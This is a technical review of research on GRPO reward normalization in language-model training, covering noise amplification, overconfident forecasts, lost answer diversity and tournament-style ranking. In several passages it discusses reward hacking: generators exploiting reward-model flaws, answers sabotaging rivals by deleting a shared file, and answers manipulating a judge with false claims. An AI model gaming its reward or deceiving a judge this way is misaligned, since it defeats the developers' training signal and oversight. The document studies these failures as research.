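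Standard-deviation normalization adds a shortfall relative to the large-group formula. With the exact mean and standard deviation, a correct answer to the 5% prompt would have an advantage of 4.36. In groups of eight, its average advantage is 2.35, because the advantage cannot exceed 2.65. The ratio is 0.54, which Bay and Yearick also obtain for the weight of the whole prompt. Whether this shortfall does harm depends on whether the arcsine objective was desirable.

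Yang and colleagues also tested a correction that gives correct answers more weight on hard prompts and less on easy ones. It raised the average score of Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5% to 48.7%. This suggests that emphasizing hard prompts can help, but it could help even if the original advantages were unbiased.

### How nearly equal scores amplify noise

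Nearly equal scores cause a different problem. Suppose a judge model scores three answers 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. Their standard deviation is 0.041, so the GRPO advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would give the same advantages. If the answers are equally good and the judge's scores vary by a few hundredths between readings, this noise changes the policy as much as a real difference between a worthless answer and a perfect one would.

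*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each reward as a true value plus random noise. The variance of the rewards within a group is then roughly the variance of the true values plus the variance of the noise. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives every prompt the same total variance, however much of it is noise.

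Suppose the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 on two prompts, while the true quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.30 on the first and 0.02 on the second. Noise then accounts for 3% of the variance on the first prompt and 86% on the second. Under mean-centred training, the typical advantage on the second prompt is less than a fifth as large as on the first, so the second prompt has little influence. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the typical advantage equally large on both prompts.

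Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies a group's signal and noise by the same factor, so it changes neither their ratio nor the sign of any advantage. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models how often noise reverses that sign. In a group of eight with normally distributed noise, an answer whose true value differs from the group mean by one standard deviation of the noise gets the wrong sign 14% of the time. If the difference is only a fifth as large, the sign is wrong 42% of the time. Mean-centred training would give those answers tiny advantages, but GRPO can give them large ones, because it widens the prize spread whenever the group's scores are close, even if only luck separates them.

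Unlike random noise, a small consistent error does not tend to cancel over many updates. If seven answers score 0.50 and an eighth scores 0.51 because the judge has a slight bias toward its formatting, GRPO gives the eighth the maximum advantage of 2.65. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, uses the term "illusory advantage" for large advantages that come from tiny differences in score. Reward models often give similar images nearly the same score, and the paper warns that a generator may then learn to exploit flaws in the reward model instead of making better images.

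Dividing by the standard deviation can also defeat a designer's attempt to keep a secondary reward small. If a bonus is the only reward that varies within a group, cutting it to a tenth shrinks the standard deviation equally, so the advantages don't change. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this in language-model agents that earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Three coefficients for the bonus, spanning a tenfold range, led to advantages of about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2, with no trend, and training collapsed each time. These advantages can exceed the limit for a group of eight because the program pooled up to 200 steps before dividing.

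Pass/fail rewards largely avoid the problem, because two different scores always differ by 1. In a group of eight with both passes and fails, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.50, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. They train models to recommend titles that people suggested in online forums, and considered rewarding each title by the share of people who named it. If only one of eight recommendations matches any suggestion, and only one person in 40 made that suggestion, its reward is 0.025 and the rest get 0. GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named it. They describe this as a worst case, and rewarding titles by share did work well in some of their runs.

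A designer can also leave out prompts whose rewards barely differ. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, sorted prompts into six equal sets by reward variance and measured the gradient from each. Rewards contributed a larger gradient where they varied more, but the gradient remained substantial even when variance was near zero, where it carried almost no useful signal. Training only on the prompts with the most varied rewards improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code.

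The small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation does little, at its usual size, to stop small score differences from producing large advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* gives a default of 0.000001, far below the standard deviation of 0.041 in the example with three scores. Raising the constant to 0.5 would shrink those advantages from ±1.22 to ±0.09. A constant that large would also straighten the payoff curve, and Davis and Recht show that it moves the pass/fail objective back towards p. As the constant grows, GRPO therefore approaches mean-centred training with a smaller step.

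## Training experiments with random outcomes and noisy scores

A model that forecasts uncertain events can take more risk just by stating a bolder probability. Forecasting therefore offers a simple test of whether dividing by the standard deviation favours risk. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9. Once the result is known, the verifier gives each forecast a log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. The log score is proper, so the honest forecast has the best average:

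| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.76 |

The bolder forecast scores lower on average and less consistently, but it scores higher than the other forecast whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. In a group of two, GRPO gives +1 to the higher score and −1 to the lower, so the bold forecast's average advantage is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Under mean-centred training, its advantage is +0.13 when the event happens and −0.55 when it doesn't, which averages −0.08. People in forecasting contests exaggerate for a similar reason when only the top score wins a prize.

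### Overconfidence in two prediction tasks

Bereket and Leskovec tested whether this happens in training. They compared GRPO with three alternatives: GRPO without the division, RLOO, and PPO, which uses a learned value model as its baseline. All four used the log score as the reward.

The first task used 10,000 synthetic yes/no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own rate of yes answers, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Instead of a language model, a table of adjustable parameters picked one of 99 forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each category. This setup allowed every forecast to be compared with the true probability.

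The second task trained a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on data from a published experiment that used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes in human cells. The model had to give the probability, from 1% to 99%, that turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. It gave four answers per prompt during training and was tested on genes it had not seen.

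Bereket and Leskovec measured overconfidence by sorting the forecasts into ten bins and averaging the gap between the forecasts and the actual frequency of yes answers in each bin. This average, the expected calibration error, is zero for perfectly calibrated forecasts.

| Algorithm | Calibration error, synthetic | Accuracy, synthetic | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
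| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

In the synthetic task, the model trained with GRPO ended up forecasting 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category with a rate below one half. True rates drawn evenly from between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, so a forecast of 0.99 is too high by 0.24 on average, which accounts for the size of the calibration error.

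Accuracy depends only on whether a forecast is on the right side of 50%, so it didn't fall. A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed that forecasts under GRPO no longer distinguished a category with a 55% rate from one with a 95% rate. The probability that a random yes question received a higher forecast than a random no question, with ties counted as half, was 0.75 under GRPO and 0.82 under the other algorithms. In the gene task, the values were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively.

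The division is the most likely cause, since removing it from GRPO restored calibration. Bereket and Leskovec also tested whether clipping, which limits how far each update can move the policy, contributed. In the synthetic task, they varied the number of updates per batch (one or ten) and the limit (normal or very tight), and the results barely changed.

The gene experiment may overstate the harm to a model that a developer would use. For the other three algorithms, the researchers chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward. To see where training led, they took GRPO's checkpoint from the same point, even though its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. Stopping GRPO earlier would probably have reduced the gap.

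*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) raised the same concern a few months earlier. It argues that overconfident forecasts receive small gains when right and large penalties when wrong, and that dividing by the standard deviation weakens those penalties.

### Why the shared outcome does not cancel

An event's outcome is a shared shock, but it changes the spread of the scores as well as their average. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives some outcomes more weight than others.

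Suppose a group contains forecasts of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 for the same event. If the event happens, their log scores are −0.16, −0.11 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.045. If it doesn't, they are −1.90, −2.30 and −3.00, with a standard deviation of 0.45. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so its divisor is ten times as large when the 0.95 forecast is penalised as when it is rewarded. If the event's true probability is 0.7, the 0.95 forecast has an expected advantage of +0.45 under GRPO and −0.14 under mean-centred training.

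Bereket and Leskovec express this with an approximation for large groups. The expected GRPO advantage of a forecast is roughly

p · (r₁ − μ₁)/σ₁ + (1 − p) · (r₀ − μ₀)/σ₀,

where p is the true probability and r₁ is the forecast's score if the event happens. The average and standard deviation of the policy's scores in that case are μ₁ and σ₁, and the subscript 0 marks the same quantities when the event does not happen. Without the two divisors, this is the true advantage.

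The approximation becomes especially simple when the policy's forecasts cluster closely around some value m, with a standard deviation of δ. A forecast x then beats the average log score by about (x − m)/m if the event happens and trails it by about (x − m)/(1 − m) if it does not. The standard deviations are δ/m and δ/(1 − m), so after the division both margins have the same size, (x − m)/δ. The expected advantage is

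(2p − 1) · (x − m)/δ.

If p is above one half, this favours higher forecasts whatever the value of m, so training keeps pushing forecasts up even after they reach the honest probability. With p = 0.7, the first factor is 0.4, as in the group of two. Replacing the log score with another smooth proper score changes the slopes, but the division removes them. Under mean-centred training, the expected advantage is instead (x − m) · (p/m − (1 − p)/(1 − m)), which is zero when m equals p.

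Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages numerically for an event with a probability of 0.7. When the policy was equally likely to choose any of the 99 forecasts, GRPO's advantages were close to the true ones. Once the policy's forecasts clustered near 0.7, GRPO's advantages were too high for more confident forecasts, and the error grew as the policy became more overconfident. They found a similar pattern with the Brier score, which is based on squared error. Training can therefore improve a model's forecasts at first and then push them past the true probability, which may be why the validation reward in the gene experiment began to fall.

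### Real events with several outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended this analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. They prove that mean-centred training preserves the direction of the expected update under any proper score. When GRPO's groups are very large, the division makes training favour altered probabilities, proportional to

qₖ / (σₖ + ε).

Here qₖ is the honest probability of outcome k, σₖ is the standard deviation of the policy's scores if k happens, and ε is the small constant that prevents division by zero. The altered probabilities equal the honest ones only if σₖ is the same for every outcome.

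Suppose the honest probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and ε is negligible. If the standard deviations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, training favours a forecast of 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13, which is overconfident. If they are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, it favours 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which gives the second outcome the highest probability. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore distort a forecast without making it overconfident. Ye and colleagues show that it makes the forecast overconfident if the more likely outcomes have the smaller standard deviations.

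The proof assumes that all answers in a group rely on the same evidence, but in the experiments, the model could search for evidence separately for each answer. The searches covered an archive of news published up to the forecast date. The experiments used 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket to train GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, with 16 answers per prompt.

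To isolate the effect of the division, Ye and colleagues trained models with and without it, using either the Brier score or the log score as the reward. They tested each model on 230 later events, with 3,188 forecasts in all. For events with several outcomes, the Brier score sums the squared errors of the probabilities, so it ranges from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). A log score closer to zero is better.

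| Reward in training | Division | Brier score | Log score | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Dividing by the standard deviation worsened both scores under both rewards. For comparison, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771. Training with the division left the model's probabilities worse than before.

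Some of the difference under the Brier reward comes from invalid forecasts, such as answers with no usable probabilities, which received the worst possible score. Leaving them out shrinks the gap from 0.090 to about 0.042 (averages of about 0.714 with the division and 0.672 without it). The log-reward runs had few invalid forecasts, and their gap stays above 0.09. When Ye and colleagues compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs, removing the division still gave significantly better scores under both rewards.

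They also separated two ways a forecast can be poor: its probabilities may not match how often things happen, or it may fail to distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones. Most of the damage was of the first kind, and the models trained with the division were more confident. The differences in how often the top-rated outcome was correct were not significant (p = 0.099 and p = 0.114).

These results replicate the main finding of Bereket and Leskovec with a much larger model, larger groups and real events. They also cover training with the Brier score, which the earlier study only analysed numerically. Larger training steps are unlikely to explain the results, because the optimizer, Adam, largely corrects for the overall size of the gradient. But the replication covers only the comparison with and without the division, not PPO or RLOO. Its confidence intervals reflect variation between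 test questions, not how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

### Noisy scores from judges and reward models

The score can also be random when a judge model gives the same answer different scores each time. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*. They used 100 prompts with 16 answers each and scored each answer ten times. With scores from a judge model alone, an answer's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time. Adding programs that check explicit requirements, such as a word limit, reduced this to 11.8%.

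Because the division can magnify such noise, Li and colleagues, who developed DARLING, tested whether removing the division improves open-ended writing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight answers per prompt and a reward model that gives each answer a continuous score. They compared training with and without the division under three rewards. One used quality alone. The other two multiplied quality by how much an answer differed from the rest of its group, with one measuring differences in wording and the other differences in meaning.

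| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate, with → without division | Arena-Hard win rate, with → without | Distinct answers, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% → 52.6% | 61.1% → 68.1% | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5% → 53.8% | 65.3% → 71.9% | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6% → 55.2% | 69.7% → 68.8% | 3.35 → 5.49 |

The win rates measure how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The Arena-Hard figures cover only creative writing, and each has a margin of error of three to four points. The last column shows how many answers to the same prompt differed in meaning.

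Removing the division improved eight of the nine results. GPT-4o scored these results and was not the reward model used in training, so the gains are not just higher scores from the model that supplied the rewards. The quality reward gives the cleanest comparison, because the other two rewards depend on the rest of the group and so create a contest even without the division. In mathematics, where rewards were pass/fail based on an answer key, the division made little difference.

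This pattern fits the view that division amplifies noise, but Li and colleagues did not vary the amount of noise. Their mathematics experiments also used different models and tasks, so noise is not the only difference between the two settings. The increase in distinct answers also does not show whether the policy took more or less risk, because a model can write many different answers of equal quality or repeat one kind of answer whose quality varies widely.

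Weng and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the division. Their reward combined a judge's overall mark with a checklist for each prompt and programs that checked explicit requirements. In the version without the division, they multiplied every mean-centred advantage by 6 to keep the updates about as large as with the division. Because this factor was the same for every group, groups with nearly equal scores no longer received extra weight.

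The two versions improved at a similar rate at first. The one without the division then improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check. Weng and colleagues call this a diagnostic experiment and show a single training curve for each version. The training reward came from the same scoring system that guided the updates, so the IFEval result is better evidence that the model improved.

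Removing the division doesn't always help. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools, with one reward for correct tool calls and another for correct format. Without the division, average accuracy over five runs fell slightly, from 30.2% to 29.3%, but the share of answers in the correct format fell from 76.3% to 0%. *GDPO* attributes this to unstable training. Another possible explanation is that the division had given full weight to groups in which only the format reward varied.

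### Risk-taking or reweighting

The overconfident models took more risk, since their forecasts' scores varied more and were worse on average than those of honest forecasts. But tournament theory predicts that contestants take more risk when few can win, and none of these experiments changed the number of winners. The formulas for large groups also explain the overconfidence without any contest. A program that took the average and standard deviation for each result from a separate batch of answers could train on one forecast at a time and still favour overconfidence.

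Reweighting therefore better explains most of the effect. GRPO resembles a tournament here in one way, because a bold forecast's prize is about the same size whether it wins narrowly or loses badly. But in a large group, this happens because GRPO treats different results of the event alike, not because the answers compete with each other.

In a group of two, the tournament and the reweighting give the same advantages, so an experiment with groups of that size can't distinguish them. Bereket and Leskovec used groups of four for the gene task, where either could explain the result. The tournament is a less likely explanation in *ALPHABET*, which used groups of 16. Bereket and Leskovec's numerical calculation is the strongest evidence for reweighting, because the bias was still present in groups of 1,000. Neither study varied the group size in training.

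The synthetic task would allow a better test, because the experimenter knows the true rates and the program could draw a separate result for each forecast instead of one for the whole group. A single result would then no longer change the spread of the whole group's scores, which would remove the reweighting in large groups. Any effect of finishing ahead of the other answers would remain in small groups.

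The table shows the expected advantage GRPO would give forecasts of 0.9 for an event with a probability of 0.7, if half the forecasts in each group were 0.9 and the other half 0.7.

| Group size | One result for the whole group | A separate result for each forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| 4 | +0.40 | +0.21 |
| 8 | +0.40 | +0.03 |
| Very large | +0.40 | −0.10 |

Under mean-centred training, the figure would be −0.08 in every cell. Overconfidence caused by competition within the group should disappear in large groups, but overconfidence caused by reweighting should remain as long as the group shares one result. Drawing separate results within the group would show how much of the overconfidence in small groups comes from competition.

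Such an experiment should use several group sizes, because the effect of the division may not change smoothly with group size. Gao and colleagues found this when they gave answers a bonus for differing from the rest of the group. In their calculations, the division reduced the share of the leading answer from 0.875 to 0.686 in groups of four, made almost no difference in groups of six, and reduced the share from 0.792 to 0.713 in groups of eight. When they trained models with groups of four and eight, the shares were within 0.01 of the calculated values.

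A different test is needed when the judge is noisy. An experimenter could have the judge score each answer many times and train the model on the average. If the division does harm by amplifying noise, its disadvantage should shrink as the number of scores per answer grows. If the harm comes instead from changing the payoff to risk, the disadvantage should persist even with precise scores but shrink in larger groups, where the payoff curve is straighter.

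## Training experiments where answers are ranked or rewarded against each other

When a designer adds a bonus for differing from the rest of the group, an answer that repeats another reduces the bonus for both. Mean-centred training scores each answer against the group average, and the other answer's loss lowers that average, which helps the first answer. Training should therefore leave more repetition than the designer wanted, especially in small groups. This is a mild form of the sabotage prediction. Gao and colleagues tested it on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, and predicted where training would end before they ran it.

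One set of experiments compared mean-centred training with REINFORCE, whose baseline comes from outside the group, and with Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward. Most of the runs did not divide rewards by their standard deviation.

### Four options with exact probabilities

In the simplest task, the model answered each prompt with one of four letters, so its output layer gave the exact probability of each answer. The letters had qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. An answer's reward was its quality plus the share of the other answers in its group that differed from it.

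If the policy picks an option with probability π, an answer choosing that option can expect a bonus of 1 − π. Training settles where every option still in use has the same value of

quality − w · π,

where w is the weight that the method gives to the bonus: 2 for Team-GRPO, 1 for REINFORCE and (G − 2)/(G − 1) for mean-centred training. In groups of four, mean-centred training has a weight of 2/3, and the best two options balance at probabilities of 0.875 and 0.125, where both have a value of 0.417. The other two options disappear because their quality is below 0.417.

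| Method | Group size | Predicted probabilities | Best option after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-centred | 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Mean-centred | 4 | 0.875, 0.125, 0, 0 | 0.878 |
| Mean-centred | 8 | 0.792, 0.208, 0, 0 | 0.797 |
| REINFORCE | 2, 4 and 8 | 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.750 to 0.758 |
| Team-GRPO | 2, 4 and 8 | 0.537, 0.287, 0.138, 0.037 | 0.532 to 0.541 |

In each of the twelve runs with an exact prediction, the four probabilities differed from it by a total of at most 0.018. In groups of two, mean-centred training always ended on the best option, even with a bonus five times as large. In groups of four, tripling the bonus gave almost the same probabilities as Team-GRPO, as the theory predicts.

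REINFORCE is the control for the sabotage prediction because it removes the contest but keeps the bonus. Compared with REINFORCE, mean-centred training raised the share of the best option by about 0.24 in groups of two, 0.13 in groups of four and 0.05 in groups of eight. The prediction therefore holds, including the decline with group size. But REINFORCE also raised that share by about 0.21 compared with Team-GRPO, because it does not account for the harm repetition does to the other answers. In groups of eight, most of the lost variety came from this omission and only a small part from the contest.

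Repetition is a weak kind of sabotage because it lowers the reward of the answer that repeats as much as that of the answer it copies. In groups of two, these losses cancel, so training neither discourages nor encourages repetition. A stronger test would let an answer spoil a rival's work with little loss to itself, for example by deleting a file that both need.

The runs that divided by the standard deviation ended with the best option at about 0.7 in groups of four and eight. That is below the REINFORCE figure, so in this task the division offset the narrowing effect of the contest.

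### Matching a population's opinions

GlobalOpinionQA is a set of survey questions with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Gao and colleagues asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country. Each answer's reward was twice the share of respondents who chose it, minus the share of the other answers in its group that matched it. Maximizing the group's average reward would make the model give each answer as often as the population does.

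In groups of two, the penalty for matching is the same for both answers, so it doesn't affect their advantages. The advantages then depend only on which answer is more popular with respondents, and the model should learn to give the most popular answer every time. The table shows this prediction for a question on which opinion splits 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, along with the measured error on 510 questions the model had not seen. The error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's share for each answer and the population's.

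| Method | Group size | Predicted shares (%) | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 0.197 |
| Mean-centred | 2 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0.491 |
| Mean-centred | 4 | 72.5, 27.5, 0, 0 | 0.181 |
| Mean-centred | 8 | 67.5, 32.5, 0, 0 | 0.179 |
| REINFORCE | 2 | 63.3, 33.3, 3.3, 0 | 0.131 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 45, 30, 15, 10 | 0.081 |
| Team-GRPO | 4 | 45, 30, 15, 10 | 0.074 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 45, 30, 15, 10 | 0.077 |

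After mean-centred training in groups of two, at least 90% of the model's samples agreed with one another on 97% of the test items, up from 17% of items before training. Training made the model a worse guide to public opinion. Adding the division changed little, with an error of 0.508 in groups of two and 0.207 in groups of four.

Larger groups should bring mean-centred training closer to REINFORCE, but the error hardly changed between groups of four and eight. This may be noise. Fifty steps before the end of training, the error in groups of eight was 0.153, and repeated runs of the same method differed by up to 0.042. Every run also used 256 answers per step, so runs with larger groups covered fewer questions per step.

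Another run isolates the effect of subtracting the group mean. If the baseline came from outside the group, doubling the penalty for matching would lead to the population's shares. Subtracting the group mean instead adds a push towards repetition that shrinks as the group grows. In groups of four, the error was 0.096 with the doubled penalty and 0.074 with Team-GRPO. In groups of eight, where theory predicts almost no gap, the errors were 0.073 with the doubled penalty and 0.077 with Team-GRPO. When rewards depend on the group, subtracting the mean therefore encourages repetition as well as reducing noise, although the harm can be small.

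### Open-ended answers and a larger bonus

NoveltyBench tests whether a model can give several good answers to an open-ended request. It takes ten answers to each prompt and counts how many are meaningfully different. Its utility score adds up the quality of the new answers, giving later ones less weight.

Gao and colleagues trained on 4,000 user prompts with a DARLING-style reward, quality × (1 + λ × distance). They set λ to 2 and averaged the results over three runs.

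| Method | Group size | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility | Quality of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| Mean-centred | 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Mean-centred | 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO | 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| Team-GRPO | 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the model trained with the mean-centred method in groups of two gave 23 in seven of ten samples. The Team-GRPO model gave six different primes. But mean-centred training produced better single answers, so a user who wants only one might prefer it.

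The reward model used in training and the benchmark's scorer come from the same family, which could favour answers that suit both. Using Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge on 100 of the prompts gave similar results. In groups of two, the judge counted 2.27 distinct answers after mean-centred training, 4.36 after Team-GRPO, and 4.09 for the untrained model.

Increasing the bonus made answers less varied under mean-centred training. In groups of two, raising λ from 0.25 to 1 and then 2 reduced the average distance between answers late in training from 0.193 to 0.186 and then 0.147. Under Team-GRPO, raising λ from 1 to 2 and then 4 increased the distance from 0.231 to 0.249 and then 0.293. The formula for two answers predicts this. The number of distinct answers under mean-centred training, however, was 3.10, 3.19 and 2.65 at λ values of 0.25, 1 and 2, so clear harm came only with the increase from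 1 to 2.

The NoveltyBench experiments lack the REINFORCE comparison that separated competition from neglect in the four-option task. Exact calculations on a small version of the problem suggest that competition matters more here. With a DARLING-type reward, REINFORCE reached 98% of Team-GRPO's group reward, while mean-centred training reached 83% in groups of two, 90% in groups of four and 96% in groups of eight.

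Larger groups don't always help. Another reward in those calculations multiplies correctness by the number of different strategies in the group. Mean-centred training reached 67% of Team-GRPO's reward in groups of two but only 44% in groups of eight, where it converged on a single correct strategy. REINFORCE's share of Team-GRPO's reward also fell, from 100% to 83%.

### Ranking answers in a knockout bracket

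Some training methods rank answers on purpose. Trip planning has no answer key, so designers usually ask a judge model to score each plan. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *ArenaRL* that these scores become less useful as the model improves, because the plans in a group grow similar and their scores bunch together. In one group they examined, the judge's scores for the same plan varied from one reading to the next about as much as scores varied between different plans.

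ArenaRL ranks the plans in a seeded knockout bracket, like the draw at a tennis championship:

1. The model writes one plan by always choosing the most likely next token, and samples the rest at random.
2. The judge compares each sampled plan with the first one, which gives a rough order called the seeding.
3. The top seed meets the bottom seed, the second seed meets the second from bottom, and so on. Winners advance.
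4. A plan's rank depends on how far it gets. Average scores from its matches separate plans that go out in the same round.

ArenaRL gives each plan a reward of 1 − rank/(G − 1), where the best plan has rank 0. These rewards are evenly spaced, like win rates without ties, so ArenaRL is a rank-order tournament in the strict sense.

The bracket needs 14 comparisons for eight plans and 30 for sixteen, while comparing every pair would take 28 and 120. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with five designs and tested it on 250 travel requests. The win rate is how often two judge models preferred the trained model's plan to a reference plan.

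| Design | Comparisons for eight plans | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | – | 16.4% |
| Comparison with the first plan only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system, pairing plans with equal records | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination, seeded draw | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 32.9% |

With 250 requests, sampling error alone could be about 3 percentage points, so the test cannot distinguish between the closest designs. It also doesn't show that single elimination beats double elimination, because only the single-elimination bracket was seeded.

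The gains over scoring each answer separately are much larger. With sixteen plans per group, ArenaRL's win rate on travel requests was 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO trained on the judge's scores. On research tasks, ArenaRL produced a valid report 99% of the time, compared with 17% for GRPO. When only valid reports were counted, ArenaRL won 64.3% of its comparisons and GRPO won 25.2%. On three writing benchmarks, ArenaRL's average score was 80.3, compared with 73.6 for GRPO.

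Besides ranking, ArenaRL and GRPO also differed in what the judge read. ArenaRL's judge read the reasoning and tool use as well as the final answer, while GRPO's judge read only the answer. Qwen3-Max, one of the two models that evaluated the results, had also been the judge in training.

### How much of the gain comes from ranking

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) provide a closer comparison in *ArenaFlow*, a follow-up from the same research group. They retrained several methods with the same base model and judge, using sixteen plans per group and eight groups per step. One of these methods rewards final answers by their win rates, as *Pref-GRPO* does for images.

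| Method | What the judge reads | Model calls per step | Win rate on travel requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Final answers, one at a time | 128 | 16.4% |
| Pref-GRPO | Final answers, every pair | 960 | 32.2% |
| ArenaRL | Whole attempts, in a bracket | 240 | 35.9% |
| ArenaFlow | Whole attempts, in a bracket | 248 | 55.4% |

GRPO and Pref-GRPO both judge only final answers and start from the same supervised training, so judging the reasoning can't explain the difference in their results. Comparing answers with each other roughly doubled the win rate, but it also used 7.5 times as many judge calls, and more judgments reduce noise even when answers aren't compared. A fair control would score each answer seven or eight times and train on the average.

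ArenaFlow's extra gain comes largely from features other than ranking. Its judge also identifies the steps that decided each match, which earn extra credit, and extracts useful strategies, which the model receives as advice on later tasks. Removing the strategies lowered the win rate from 55.4% to 41.2%, while removing only the extra credit lowered it to 48.6%.

The follow-up also reduces the concern about using the same judge for training and evaluation. ArenaFlow did about as well with GPT-5 as the training judge, with a win rate of 56.8%, even though GPT-5 was not one of the evaluators. The evaluators may still favor the same kinds of answers as GPT-5. ArenaRL's judge reads each pair in both orders, which offsets a preference for whichever answer comes first but not a preference for longer answers. Human and model verdicts agreed in 73.9% of the ArenaRL comparisons that people checked.

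Ranking or rewarding answers against each other makes them compete but leaves little opportunity for sabotage. If the judge compares two answers fairly, one can lower the other's reward only by beating it. One answer's reward then rises as the other's falls, so subtracting the group mean strengthens the incentive to win without changing its direction. An answer could still sabotage its rival by manipulating the judge, for instance by including false claims about the rival.

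### Win rates and small score differences

*Pref-GRPO* argues that win rates also reduce reward hacking. It reports experiments on FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, with eight images per group. When the reward was a score from the UnifiedReward model, scores kept rising while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With another reward model, HPSv2, the images became badly oversaturated at around step 160. The paper attributes both failures to the illusory advantages created when GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Consistent with this explanation, HPSv2's scores were closer together and the images trained on them deteriorated sooner.

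Another run kept the UnifiedReward scores but converted them into win rates within each group. The sample images darkened much less, so the format of the reward matters even if the judge stays the same. Using win rates raised the result on the paper's test of how well images match their prompts only slightly, from 63.6 to 64.3. Switching to a judge that compares images directly raised it to 69.5. When 10% of that judge's verdicts were flipped at random during training, the result was still 67.9.

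The paper's explanation for the improvement is incomplete, because win rates also magnify small differences in score. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 give GRPO advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Converting the scores to win rates gives the same advantages.

Converting scores to win rates matters when the scores are unevenly spaced. If the top score is 0.60 instead of 0.53, its advantage rises to +1.70 when computed from scores but stays at +1.34 when computed from win rates. In a group of eight, an extreme score can have an advantage of at most +2.65, while first place in a strict ranking has an advantage of +1.53. Win rates may therefore reduce reward hacking by limiting the reward for an image that exploits a flaw much more than the others do. They would still reward the darkest image if the judge preferred it.

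### Why pass/fail training can narrow answers without a contest

Answers can also become less varied when their rewards do not depend on one another. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) models the answers to a prompt as a few recurring approaches, some correct and some wrong. In the model, every correct approach earns the same expected reward, but the correct approach that is most common at the start eventually takes over.

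The reason is that training samples a common approach more often and so reinforces it more often. If yᵢ is the share of correct answers that use approach i, it changes at the rate

κ · yᵢ · (yᵢ − Σ yⱼ²),

where κ is positive as long as the verifier does better than chance. With two approaches at 60% and 40%, the sum of squares is 0.52, so the first grows and the second shrinks. Suppose the model starts with an error rate of 50% and has only one wrong approach. By the time the error rate has fallen to 1%, the leading approach makes up about 83% of the correct answers. Wrong approaches do the opposite and become more evenly spread as they disappear.

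The other answers in the group don't cause this result, even though it looks like a winner-take-all contest. REINFORCE with a baseline from outside the group has the same expected update direction, so it would follow the same path. Dividing by the standard deviation changes only how fast the policy moves along that path, so the 83% figure above is the same with or without the division.

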